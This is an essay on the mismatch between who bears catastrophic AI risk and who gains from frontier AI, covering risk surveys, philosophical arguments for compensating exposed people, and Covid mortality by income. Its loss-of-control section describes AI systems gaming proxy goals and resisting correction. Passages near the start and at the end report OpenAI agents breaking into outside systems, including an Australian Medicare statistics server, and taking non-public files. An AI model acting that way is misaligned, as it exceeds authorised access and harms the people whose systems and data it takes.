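# Who Bears Catastrophic AI Risk and Who Receives the Promised Benefits

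## What the mismatch is, and the terms needed to state it

A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable AI systems. Some of the people who do this work believe it risks a catastrophe for humanity. Everyone alive shares that risk, and people not yet born may share it too. The profits go mainly to the companies' shareholders and to the countries where the companies are headquartered.

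An AI catastrophe on the scale that some researchers fear could kill a farmer in Malawi as easily as a shareholder in California. But if the danger passes, the shareholder owns part of a very large business, and even his neighbour without shares lives in a country that can tax and regulate that business. The farmer has never used a chatbot, owns no shares and has no vote in any country that hosts a leading AI company. *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (Vashistha, 2026) observes that people outside the two leading countries have little say in how the technology is built, tested or governed.

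Both the farmer and the shareholder are exposed persons, meaning that frontier AI development puts their lives or basic interests at risk. Some hold that the companies owe the farmer compensation, because people who put others at risk should pay them for it. Others hold that the companies owe her nothing, because the danger is speculative, because everybody puts everybody else at some risk, or because AI will leave her better off anyway.

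### Frontier AI and the routes to catastrophe

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These systems write, program and reason across many subjects, and they increasingly work as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. The developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek in China. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death, lasting loss of human control, or extinction. Researchers describe several routes to such an outcome. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives short definitions of the main ones, taken from an overview by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues.

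One route is misuse, in which a person or group deliberately uses AI to do harm. The standard example is a terrorist who uses an AI system to help make a deadly pathogen. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that AI has already helped scientists design new viruses for legitimate purposes, so part of this capability exists.

People can lose control of an AI system without anyone intending harm. Developers train a system towards a measurable stand-in for what they want, and a capable system may satisfy the stand-in while defeating its purpose. Having more resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so a system with a faulty goal may also resist attempts to correct it. In the summer of 2026, about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company during a test of how far AI would go to solve a problem. People worried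 about loss of control can point out that nobody had authorised the hack, while optimists can point out that people discovered it and promised closer monitoring. Optimists described in the Los Angeles Times expect people to keep discovering and responding to such incidents, since even a very strong AI system would need humans to build and control things in the physical world.

Conflict is the third route. Competing armed forces may hand decisions to autonomous weapons, and an accident between two automated forces could escalate before any human reviewed it. Rivalry between companies has a similar effect, because a company that holds back alone falls behind. Carelessness can add to any of these dangers, as when a company fails to stop thieves from copying a powerful model.

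### How likely a catastrophe is

The largest of the recent surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016. It collected answers for its fourth round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It asked respondents how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25% and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. This overstates the disagreement a little, since three quarters of the respondents put the chance at 1% or more.

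The Forecasting Research Institute asked a narrower question and got lower figures. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked a panel in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, and at 10% if by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. For the period up to 2030, the corresponding figures were 0.08% and 1%. The question excludes permanent loss of control without mass death, so these figures do not correct those from the AI Impacts survey.

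MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a much more alarming result. Its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 areas of AI risk carry at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The study probably uses a lower threshold for "catastrophic", since it covers fraud and loss of privacy as well as weapons. The recruitment could also have biased the result. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that some experts nominated themselves or came through colleagues. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 finished the survey.

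Developers have given their own assessments of the risk. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that things could go "really quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilization, and has put the chance of this at between 10% and 25%. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Both quotations appear in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for halting the race, so they may have been chosen for their starkness. But more recent remarks express similar concern. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on keeping AI systems in line with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. The same week the AI researcher Paul Christiano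 said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

Some cynics think the companies advertise the danger to attract regulation that would keep out new competitors. This could explain what a chief executive says in public, but it does not explain well why Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic that week and accused both it and OpenAI, his earlier employer, of gambling with people's lives.

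Individual estimates of the probability of AI "doom" vary widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01%, for the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and notes that people mean different things by "doom". Kauk reports that even when respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey answered a question with the same wording, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

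All of these numbers have weak foundations because nobody can work out a rate from past cases of a new technology taking control from humanity. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI, told the BBC in September 2026 that "nobody knows how to estimate it", and in the same answer called 10% within a decade not unreasonable, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

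The survey answers also depend on the wording. In its latest round, AI Impacts asked when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and the answer was 2042. When it asked instead about automating every occupation, the answer was 2098. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and AI Impacts cannot fully explain the 56-year gap. Answers about extinction could easily be just as sensitive to wording. Only about 10% of the invited researchers replied, and staff at the frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the journals and conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list.

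Repeating an estimate can make it look more reliable than it is. Kauk asked 241 AI language models the 2023 survey question. Their median answer was 10%, and their answers varied far less than those of human researchers. He does not treat this as independent evidence, since the models have probably learned from the published polls.

Many researchers also expect AI to do good on the whole. In a small poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026, 48.5% expected a good long-run effect on humanity and 9.7% expected an extremely negative one, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Somebody can expect a good outcome and still put the chance of disaster at 10% without contradiction.

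Low estimates of the risk matter as much as high ones for the question of payment. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) uses a 1% risk of extinction over the next two decades as a benchmark. He admits that the true figure is uncertain and points out that Covid-19 had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. With roughly eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths. A 0.01% chance, the upper limit of LeCun's estimate, would still mean 800,000. Either number would be serious in any other industry, but a payment proportional to the risk would be a hundred times larger on Jones's figure than on LeCun's. The estimates give a reason to ask what the companies owe, but they are far too imprecise to set an amount.

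### Compensation, fairness and the timing of payment

In economics, an externality is a cost that an activity places on outsiders. A risk externality is a risk that an activity places on people who neither take part in it nor agreed to it. A driver who speeds through a village creates one for the pedestrians. The farmer in Malawi is in the same position as the pedestrians. The California shareholder is not, or not fully, because he chose to invest in the activity.

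Compensation is payment someone owes a particular person for imposing a loss or a risk on them. A builder who drops a beam on a neighbour's car owes the neighbour for the damage, even if the neighbour is rich. Distributive justice concerns the fair division of goods among people, regardless of who caused their present position. For example, a town may give free school meals to poor children without establishing who made their parents poor.

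Compensation and distributive justice can divide the same sum of money differently. Compensation depends on who has exposed whom to risk, and how badly. It would give something to a wealthy person in Norway who has no part in AI, because she is exposed too. Distributive justice might give her nothing and the farmer a great deal, even if AI carried no risk.

Payment can also come at different times. Ex ante compensation is payment for bearing a risk before anyone knows the outcome. For example, a window cleaner who earns extra for working on tall buildings keeps the money whether or not he falls. Ex post compensation is payment for harm after it has happened, as when an airline pays the families of passengers who died in a crash.

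Legal systems mostly compensate people after they are harmed, which could work for smaller AI disasters. The median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Such an event would leave victims who could sue and, in many cases, a company that could pay. If a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, some 800 million people, no company could pay the claims. Extinction would leave no claimants or courts, so any compensation for that risk would have to be paid beforehand.

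### Claims, amounts and pledges

The farmer's exposure to the risk may be enough to give her a claim against the companies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his co-authors Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn lean toward this view in their Risk Compensation Principle, a proposal that policymakers consider compensating people for the risk of harm that others' activities impose on them. But people drive, fly and heat their homes every day without paying each stranger they slightly endanger, and most of them regard this as a fair exchange. AI might also lower the farmer's total risk of death by speeding up medicine. Jones reports from earlier work that fairly large risks of extinction can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality. That result supports the view that the companies owe nothing, provided that the new treatments reach the people who bear the risk, and it is uncertain whether they would reach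 the farmer.

How much each claim is worth depends on the probability of catastrophe, the value placed on a life, and whether that value should vary with income or age. It also depends on whether people who do not yet exist can hold a claim.

Existing pledges may not reach the people who have claims, or may reach them for reasons unrelated to AI risk. A pledge is a public promise by a company, founder or foundation to give money, shares or services for wider benefit. AI companies and their founders mostly present their pledges as public benefit or philanthropy, and do not generally describe them as payment for risk. Judging a pledge as repayment therefore applies a test that its donor never offered to meet. A donor who fails the test has not broken a promise, and the money may still do a great deal of good. A fund for the citizens of another country would exclude the farmer in Malawi. A foundation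 that buys mosquito nets might well reach her, but only because she is poor, and it would give her the same net if nobody had ever built an AI system.

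## Why exposure to risk might give someone a claim to payment

A donor can help the farmer in Malawi without owing her anything. Anyone who argues that AI companies do owe her something must explain why exposure to a risk creates a claim to payment even before any harm occurs. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) offers an explanation in two paragraphs on risk externalities.

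### The argument from risk externalities

Bostrom and his co-authors write about superintelligence. They assume that it could arrive this century and bring some existential risk with it, and they do not try to prove either point. Their example is a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence and would bear her share of the risk all the same. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

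1. The creation of superintelligent AI carries some existential risk, and every human being is exposed to it.
2. Many of these people neither take part in the project nor consent to it.
3. Fairness requires that a person in this position receive a commensurate portion of the benefits if things turn out well.
4. AI development should therefore provide a reasonable degree of compensation or benefit-sharing to everyone it exposes to risk.

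Bostrom and colleagues present this conclusion only as a desideratum, a desirable feature of policy, for people who give some weight to fairness. Someone who gives fairness no weight can accept every fact about the girl and still refuse to pay her. Bostrom and colleagues offer that person a self-interested reason to share. Nobody is sure who will build superintelligence first, and extra money matters less to people who already have a lot, so most people would gain from an arrangement that works like insurance. But this reason doesn't depend on the risk to the girl, and it would weaken as soon as the winner became obvious.

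They also leave the size of each person's share open. In their argument they write of a "commensurate portion", but in their closing list of desiderata they ask only that everyone get "some share". *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a reader's summary posted online, calls this "proportional benefit", which is stronger than the list's wording. Those who qualify include "at least" everyone alive when the dangerous transition happens, so people born later could also qualify.

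The girl receives her share only if AI turns out well. This makes sense if the bad outcome is extinction, because money would then be useless to her. It works less well for someone who bears the risk for fifteen years and dies of something else before the benefits arrive.

The same reasoning applies to other dangerous activities, so *Who Bears Catastrophic AI Risk and Who Receives the Promised Benefits* generalises it into the Risk Compensation Principle. The case for paying people exposed to a risk is strongest when nobody could fully compensate the victims afterwards, for example because they are dead or because whoever is responsible has too little money or insurance. A large AI catastrophe could both kill people and cause more harm than those responsible could pay for.

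In a footnote they warn that a careless version of the principle could discourage useful experiments and innovation. Suppose a company expects to make $10 million from a new medical technique that imposes a risk worth $20 million on outsiders but also brings them $100 million in benefits for which the company cannot charge. The company would go ahead if it did not have to pay for the risk. If it has to pay and earns nothing for the benefits, it will drop the technique, and the world will be $90 million worse off. AI companies could make the same complaint if their systems help people who never pay them.

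### Individual consent

If the risk is real, the premise that everyone is exposed holds for the worst outcome, since extinction would kill the girl along with everybody else. Nobody asked her permission to take that risk.

A chatbot subscriber's position is more complicated because she helps to fund the developer. But paying for help with her emails is not the same as agreeing to a risk of extinction. She would face the same risk if she cancelled her subscription, so even if she did agree to it, her consent would mean little.

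Requiring everyone's actual consent to a risk is not workable, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk points out that this rule would let any resident of a town veto all driving there. People would block one another and create "a society of stalemates". Under the same rule, one person could stop an AI project that everyone else in the world wanted.

Some philosophers appeal to hypothetical consent, imagining people who choose the rules of a society before they know who they will be in it. John Harsanyi thought these people would choose the arrangement with the best average prospects, which could include a risky technology if its benefits were large enough. John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, and few positions seem much worse than that of a child who dies in a catastrophe before receiving any of the benefits. So the two versions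 could easily give opposite answers about AI. The encyclopedia entry is sceptical of both, because not knowing one's place in society is very different from not knowing whether a technology is safe.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) describes a person's rights as a boundary that others may cross with her permission. He accepts that getting permission is sometimes impossible or prohibitively expensive, as when the person has taken a vow of silence in a monastery. He thinks it may then be acceptable to act first and compensate her afterwards, but only if the act also does enough good.

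The fact that people have not consented to the risk from AI does not prove that anyone owes them money, since pedestrians have not consented to the risk from drivers either. But AI companies cannot argue that these people agreed to bear the risk for a price, as workers do when they take dangerous jobs for higher wages. A government might claim to have accepted the risk on their behalf, but that would not be their own consent.

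### Whether a risk that never materialises is a loss

If advanced AI turns out well and the girl lives to ninety, it is not obvious that the companies took anything from her. Philosophers call a risk that never turns into harm a pure risk.

Maheshwari (2021) examines the view that imposing a pure risk is wrong because the risk itself is harmful. On one version of this view, a person at risk is already worse off because the risk frustrates her preferences or reduces her autonomy. On another, the risk harms her through its effects, such as anxiety. Maheshwari argues that only the second version is plausible.

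The girl has never heard of AI, so she does not worry about it. If the companies owed money only for anxiety, they would owe it to people who read alarming news about AI but not to her. An argument for paying her must therefore explain what is wrong with putting her at risk even if she never finds out.

Oberdiek's *Imposing Risk* (2017) argues that the risks of modern life call for moral assessment because they come mostly from other people. He holds that a risk can wrong someone by reducing her autonomy, whether or not she notices it. The legal scholar Kenneth Simons explains the idea through Oberdiek's comparison with a trap in his 2018 review of the book for Jotwell. Someone who lays a trap on a path removes the safe option of walking there. A person who never goes that way escapes injury, but she had fewer safe options than she thought. A drunk driver similarly reduces the safe options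 of the people around him.

Oberdiek also has to explain how to measure a risk. Past frequencies are a poor guide because every event belongs to many classes. A man's chance of dying in a car crash may look different depending on whether he is classed as an American man or as a regular smoker. AI is an extreme case, since nobody knows whether to class it with electricity, with nuclear weapons or in a class of its own. Oberdiek instead measures a risk by what a reasonable person would conclude from the evidence after investigating carefully. A developer could therefore be imposing a serious risk even if it sincerely believes that its system is safe.

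He adds that people who impose risks must describe those risks in the gravest way, so that they can justify themselves to the people who bear them. Simons finds this instruction unclear. A mining company should consider the danger to miners rather than the lower average danger to everyone in coal country, but perhaps it should also consider the even higher danger to careless miners. The difficulty is worse for AI, because a company that had to adopt the gravest published estimate of doom, 99.9%, could never justify building anything.

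Simons has a more damaging objection to the idea that risk is wrong because it removes options. He imagines a surgeon who accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient, where it could cause fatal bleeding at any time. Nothing the patient does can make the bleeding more likely. The surgeon has done something terrible to the patient without making any of the patient's choices more dangerous than the others. The risk of extinction from AI is more like the sponge than the trap, because the girl cannot avoid it by staying at home or by moving to Baku.

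There may be a way to rescue the account. Rowe (2022), in *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?*, describes it as resting on a person's interest in having enough safe options. A danger the girl faces everywhere would then be especially bad, because it would leave her with no safe options. But this works only if the danger is fairly large, since almost nothing people do is perfectly safe, and an extra risk of 0.01% would hardly make a safe choice unsafe. Rowe concludes that risks defined by someone's evidence do not harm anybody. This is somewhat plausible, because a new study could double the estimated risk without changing anything in the girl's village. The legal scholar Anthony Sebok, reviewing an earlier article by Oberdiek for Jotwell in 2013, also doubted that imposing a risk reduces the autonomy of someone unaware of it.

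Simons suspects that the danger of death matters more than the loss of options. He compares two threats to a man in a chair. In the first, a gunman fires a shot that will kill the man only if he sits still, so he loses one option. In the second, a contraption will kill him if he moves, so he loses every option except sitting still. If he plans to stay in the chair, the gun is clearly the greater threat, although it leaves him far more options.

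The girl's loss may be a worse chance of staying alive. People treat such a change as a loss in ordinary life when they ask for higher wages for dangerous work or pay extra for safer cars. She suffers this loss whether or not she knows about it. But it is a loss only from the standpoint of someone who does not yet know the outcome. Once the danger has passed and she is unharmed, the case for paying her is weaker. Bostrom and colleagues would pay her only in that situation, so their proposal makes most sense as a promise made now and kept later.

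Even if it is wrong to impose a pure risk, money may not be the right response. A man who learns that a stranger played Russian roulette on him in his sleep might want the stranger in prison. Conversely, people can owe money without having done anything wrong. As Simons notes, the law sometimes holds people responsible without fault, for instance when they carry on abnormally dangerous activities. A company that blasts rock may have to pay for its neighbours' broken windows even if it took every precaution. AI companies could likewise owe the girl money even if building AI is reasonable. But the blasting company pays only for windows that break, so its liability doesn't by itself justify payment for a pure risk.

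### Ordinary risks and fair exchange

A critic can accept that risk is a loss and still object that the same argument would require drivers to pay every stranger they endanger, which we do not expect of them. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a strict right against any increase in risk would make society impossible. Any such right must therefore have exceptions, which philosophers have to work out.

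Nozick saw a difficulty with ignoring all risks below a certain size. Believers in natural rights think that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so they cannot easily dismiss a small chance of death as too minor to count. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, judges that attempts to settle which risks are compatible with people's rights have so far produced only philosophical sketches.

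A size limit would also have strange effects. According to a project page at Stockholm University, the philosopher Dennis McKerlie objected that rights theories would recommend spreading a risk so thinly that no individual has a claim. For example, a factory that is certain to kill 80 people somewhere in the world exposes each of eight billion people to a risk of one in 100 million. Extinction is different because everyone faces the whole risk, so a 1% chance of extinction is a 1% chance of death for the girl. But if the chance is 0.01%, her risk is one in 10,000, and a limit just above that would cancel everybody's claim despite 800,000 expected deaths.

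The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson judges risk-taking by what people exchange rather than by the size of the risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that one person may expose another to the risk of her driving because the other may do the same to her. People can also exchange different kinds of risks and benefits. In his view, people may expose someone to a risk if they do so within a fair social arrangement for sharing risks and benefits, and that person gains from the arrangement.

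Hansson's test explains why people rarely owe anything for the risks of ordinary driving, and why AI companies might owe the girl something. She does not build frontier AI, and permission to build it would be worthless to her. The companies expose her to a risk without facing a comparable one from her. To pass the test, they would have to include her in a fair arrangement that leaves her better off, though not necessarily by paying her cash. The benefits she can expect from AI might be enough, if they reach her.

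Charles Fried suggests that people would agree to impose normal risks of death on one another because each gains the freedom to pursue his own ends. Nozick replies that a child who dies from such a risk, as the girl in Azerbaijan could, has received no comparable benefit.

Defenders of the companies can answer that the exchange is much wider than this. According to Simons, Oberdiek gives a version of this answer when he argues that Amish farmers, who reject modern transport but still face the risk from other people's cars, benefit from a general permission to impose risks of that kind. The girl likewise benefits from strangers being allowed to try out new inventions. She uses medicines that somebody had to test, and her family never paid the people whom the tests endangered. If AI is one more invention, the companies owe her nothing extra.

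This answer depends on how one describes the activity. Nozick observed that one could call Russian roulette a way of having fun, and a dangerous factory process a way of earning a living. One could likewise describe frontier AI as innovation or as an activity that could kill everyone. The girl benefits from innovation, but it is much harder to name something she does that puts all of humanity at risk. The defence is therefore good if AI is about as dangerous as earlier inventions, but poor if the danger is anywhere near the 10% that the median researcher gave in the latest AI Impacts survey.

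To be consistent, people who think the companies owe the girl money should probably also think that countries with nuclear weapons owe her something. Bostrom and colleagues seem willing to accept conclusions like this, since they think people often overlook risk externalities outside AI.

### Prohibiting a risk or charging for it

Hansson considers the whole system of risks and benefits in which a person lives, while Nozick considers what someone who imposes a risk must do for the person who bears it. Nozick lists three ways a society can treat a risky act. It can prohibit the act and punish it even if nobody gets hurt. It can allow the act provided the risk-taker pays anyone who is harmed. Or it can allow the act provided he pays everyone he exposes to the risk, whether or not harm follows.

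Paying only the people who are harmed costs much less than paying everyone exposed to the risk. Nozick describes how people could benefit from a payment for their own deaths: while alive, they could sell the right to that payment to a company that buys many such rights. This could work for road accidents but not for extinction, because the buyers would die with the sellers, so nobody would pay anything for the right. Nozick suggests that if money cannot make up for death, the next best thing might be to pay everyone exposed to the risk of it, but he worries about the enormous cost of calculating and delivering so many payments. AI is simpler than driving in that only a few companies would have to pay, but they would still have to reach billions of people.

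Nozick also distinguishes full compensation from market compensation. Full compensation leaves the victim no worse off than if the act had never happened. Suppose the girl's family would accept the risk for $100, and a company would pay up to $500 for the right to impose it. Full compensation is then $100, and the company keeps all the gains from the deal. Market compensation is the price the two sides would have agreed on if they had bargained beforehand, somewhere between $100 and $500. Nozick knows of no acceptable theory that could determine this price without actual bargaining. The "commensurate portion" that Bostrom and his co-authors propose is closer to market compensation, because the girl would share in the gains.

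Nozick considers who should pay for the noise that airports impose on nearby homes. If a society allows the noise because the benefits of air travel exceed its costs, he thinks it fairest for the airports and airlines, and ultimately the passengers, to compensate the homeowners, since they are the ones who benefit. By analogy, AI companies could pass part of the cost of compensation on to their customers.

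Whether payment could ever make it permissible to expose someone to a catastrophic risk is an open moral question. A man might envy someone who collected $2,000 in damages for a broken arm, yet be terrified of a stranger who offered to break his arm for the same sum. Nozick thinks such fear gives society a reason to prohibit some acts outright, partly because nobody compensates the people who were afraid but escaped harm.

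Nozick's own "Principle of Compensation" is different from the Risk Compensation Principle. It covers people who are banned from doing something risky. For example, if a society bans someone with epilepsy from driving, the people made safer by the ban must compensate him for the disadvantage, because driving is a normal part of life. Nozick does not extend this to a manufacturer who merely loses his most profitable process, and an AI company that had to stop training its largest models would probably be in the same position.

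### Exposure, need and common knowledge

People can have a claim to some of the wealth from AI for reasons other than risk. Such a claim can rest on how badly off someone is, or on the common knowledge that the wealth came from. AI companies train their models on text, images and computer code that huge numbers of people produced, and they rely on centuries of public science. One could argue that those who built this knowledge, or everyone who inherits it, should share in the proceeds.

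The three grounds support claims by different people. The wealthy woman in Norway has a claim from exposure but not from need. A novelist whose books helped to train a model has a good claim from common knowledge, whether rich or poor. The girl in Azerbaijan has written nothing, so she has this claim only if human knowledge is a common inheritance. The California shareholder may have contributed a few thousand forum posts, which would give him a claim from common knowledge even though he chose to invest in the risk.

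The grounds also depend on different facts. If the girl's family won a lottery, she would lose her claim from need but keep her claim from exposure. If engineers proved that AI was safe, the companies would owe nothing for future risk, but the poor would still have a claim from need, and the novelist would still have a claim for the books in the training data.

Bostrom and colleagues list exposure and need separately. Their "universal benefit" proposal would give everyone a share as compensation for risk. Their "epsilon-magnanimity" proposal would use a tiny fraction of a vastly larger economy to satisfy values that few people oppose, such as a basic income for all. They calculate that the world economy would have to grow 50- to 75-fold from its 2017 level for 5% of it to give everyone $40,000 a year. In an economy that large, a universal income could satisfy both proposals, and the reason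 for paying it would hardly matter. With a smaller fund, the reason would matter a great deal, because paying the wealthy Norwegian for her exposure would leave less money to meet the needs of the farmer in Malawi.

### When a payment counts as compensation

A payment compensates people for AI risk only if it is made because of that risk. Suppose a builder drops a beam on his neighbour's car and later gives her an expensive watch for her birthday. Even if the watch is worth as much as the repair, he still owes her for the car unless they agree that the watch settles the matter. Similarly, a pledge that a company would have made even if AI were harmless does not compensate anyone for danger. A company could link a fund to the risk without admitting wrongdoing by announcing that the fund exists because its work puts people at risk, and by increasing it whenever the company's own estimate of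 the risk rises. The money should also come from those who impose the risk or profit from it. If Norwegian taxpayers sent cheques to people exposed to the risk, those people would be better off, but the companies would owe them as much as before.

The payment must also go to the exposed person herself. A company cannot settle its debt to the girl by giving to a museum, or even to a poorer child. Nozick makes a related point about payments after a death, which is that giving money to the victim's relatives or favourite charity has obvious flaws as far as the victim is concerned. A fund for one country's citizens can compensate them, but it does not settle any foreigner's claim. A claim also should not depend on an application form, since the girl has never heard of the companies that owe her money.

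Finally, the amount must be proportionate to the risk. It cannot be exact, because serious estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a hundred or more. But a dollar for a 1% chance of death would be an insult, and a company that paid the same for a 10% chance as for a 0.01% chance would not really be paying for risk. The company's own experts should not decide the amount alone, because, as Hansson points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, much of the danger for a non-expert may come from the possibility that the experts are wrong. If the girl receives a payment that is linked to the risk but far too small, the companies still owe her the rest.

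## Who bears the risk

If exposure to AI risk gives people a claim to payment, those who bear more of the risk should presumably have a larger claim. But "bearing the risk" can refer to how likely a person is to be harmed, how much she would lose, or whether she has any say over the danger or any way to protect herself.

People's chance of being harmed, the amount they would lose, and their control over the risk can vary separately. If a meteor is about to hit a house, the toddler and the great-grandmother inside have the same chance of dying, but the toddler would lose about eighty years of life and the great-grandmother perhaps five. Two middle-aged men with the same infection have equally long lives to lose, but the one who lives next to a good hospital is less likely to die. The pilot and passengers of an aeroplane have similar chances of crashing and similar amounts to lose, but only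 the pilot can steer.

### Extinction

Human extinction would kill everyone regardless of wealth or nationality, though a billionaire with a bunker might live a few months longer than a farmer in Malawi.

Age makes some difference to a person's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, since a catastrophe can only kill people who are still alive when it happens. If it comes in fifteen years, a 90-year-old woman will almost certainly have died of something else by then, while a ten-year-old child will probably still be alive.

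Age matters even more for the size of the loss. Someone aged 20 might have 60 years left, and someone aged 80 might have nine. A 1% chance of immediate extinction reduces the younger person's life expectancy by about seven months and the older person's by about one month. Someone who counts deaths rather than years of life lost would treat the two losses as equal.

Counting years of life lost would also shift the burden towards poor countries, because their people are younger. About half of Malawi's population are children or teenagers, compared with less than a quarter of Norway's. The average Malawian therefore probably has more years to lose than the average Norwegian, even though Norwegians live longer. People not yet born would lose their whole lives, if they count as bearing the risk.

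The inequality in control is much larger, since a Californian can at least vote for politicians who promise to regulate AI companies, and the girl in Azerbaijan will never be able to.

### Pandemics and failures of infrastructure

Most of the AI disasters that experts consider likely would leave survivors, and wealth could help determine who survives. The best recent evidence on who would die in an engineered pandemic comes from Covid-19.

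Researchers usually measure the Covid-19 pandemic's toll in excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without the pandemic. WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) estimates 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, compared with 7.0 million deaths that countries reported as Covid-19.

The Pan American Health Organization's release *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* breaks down an earlier estimate for 2020 and 2021 by national income. Lower-middle-income countries, such as India, had 53% of the deaths, upper-middle-income countries 28%, high-income countries 15% and low-income countries 4%. These shares largely follow population. High-income countries have about a sixth of the world's people, so their 15% is roughly what one would expect if wealth had made no difference.

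Death rates show the advantage of wealth more clearly. *Global Excess Mortality during COVID-19 Pandemic*, a review of 20 studies covering 79 countries, estimated 76 excess deaths per 100,000 people in high-income countries, 133 in lower-middle-income countries and 150 in upper-middle-income countries. These estimates are rough, and the uncertainty range for lower-middle-income countries (75 to 192) overlaps with the range for high-income countries (53 to 98).

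The real gap is probably wider than these rates suggest, because rich countries have more old people and Covid-19 was far more dangerous to the old. People aged 85 and over died at ten times the rate of younger adults, according to Health Policy Watch's *Zero for 52* (2026). *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) compares Germany and Iran, which each had about 83 million people in 2019. Almost two and a half times as many people died in Germany that year, mainly because Germans are older. If a pandemic killed an extra 100,000 people in each country, their excess death rates would be the same, but the increase over normal mortality would be much larger in Iran. A 60-year-old in a younger, poorer country may therefore have been in more danger than the national death rate suggests.

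Access to vaccines may explain part of the gap. Rich countries bought much of the early supply and vaccinated most of their people sooner than poor countries could. Worldwide, the pandemic was deadlier after vaccines became available. Msemburi and colleagues estimate 4.47 million excess deaths in 2020 and 10.36 million in 2021. They explain that the virus had by then reached populous societies that had largely escaped it earlier, and that in many of these places infections spread faster than vaccines. A wave in India in mid-2021 accounts for almost all of that year's sharp rise. The same could easily happen with an engineered pathogen. Even if AI helped scientists design a vaccine within days, factories would still have to make the doses and somebody would have to decide who got them first.

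But these estimates do not separate vaccinated people from unvaccinated people, so they cannot show how many lives an equal distribution of vaccines would have saved. Income alone also does not explain countries' excess death rates well. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates* found the highest national rate for 2020 and 2021 in Bulgaria, averaging about 521 excess deaths per 100,000 people a year, although Bulgaria could get vaccines as a member of the European Union. Mongolia, a poorer country, had fewer deaths than expected without a pandemic. Government policy, geography and people's willingness to get vaccinated probably mattered a great deal.

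Msemburi and colleagues warn that their estimates are least robust for sub-Saharan Africa, where people like the farmer in Malawi live. They had monthly death counts for only six of the 47 countries in the WHO's African region and used a statistical model to fill the gaps. Low-income countries had 4% of the estimated deaths and roughly 9% of the world's people. Their young populations protected them to some extent, but these figures don't show that poverty did.

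Covid-19 may also be a poor guide to a much deadlier disease. It killed about 0.06% of the world's people in 2020 and 0.13% in 2021, while the influenza pandemic of 1918 killed about 1%. Hospitals give rich countries an advantage only while beds and staff are available. If a disease killed a tenth of humanity, hospitals in Oslo might collapse almost as completely as those in Lilongwe. Wealth would probably give people less protection as the catastrophe grew, and it would give them none in an extinction.

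A rich country might suffer more than a poor one from a short infrastructure failure, but less from a long one. Suppose an AI-assisted attack shuts down electricity and electronic payments. A Californian could run out of water, food and money within days, while a Malawian farmer who grows her own maize and pays in cash might hardly notice. But Malawi imports its fuel and much of its fertiliser and medicine. If the failure lasted for months and disrupted trade, the farmer could lose her next harvest, and the United States could outbid Malawi for whatever supplies remained.

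### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 in the United States (19 June in Australia), an AI agent inside OpenAI was researching medical spending when it broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages that the Australian government released.

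OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August. On 10 September, twelve weeks after the intrusion, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It used a public address for reporting security problems, and staff did not see the message until the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the intrusion on 19 September.

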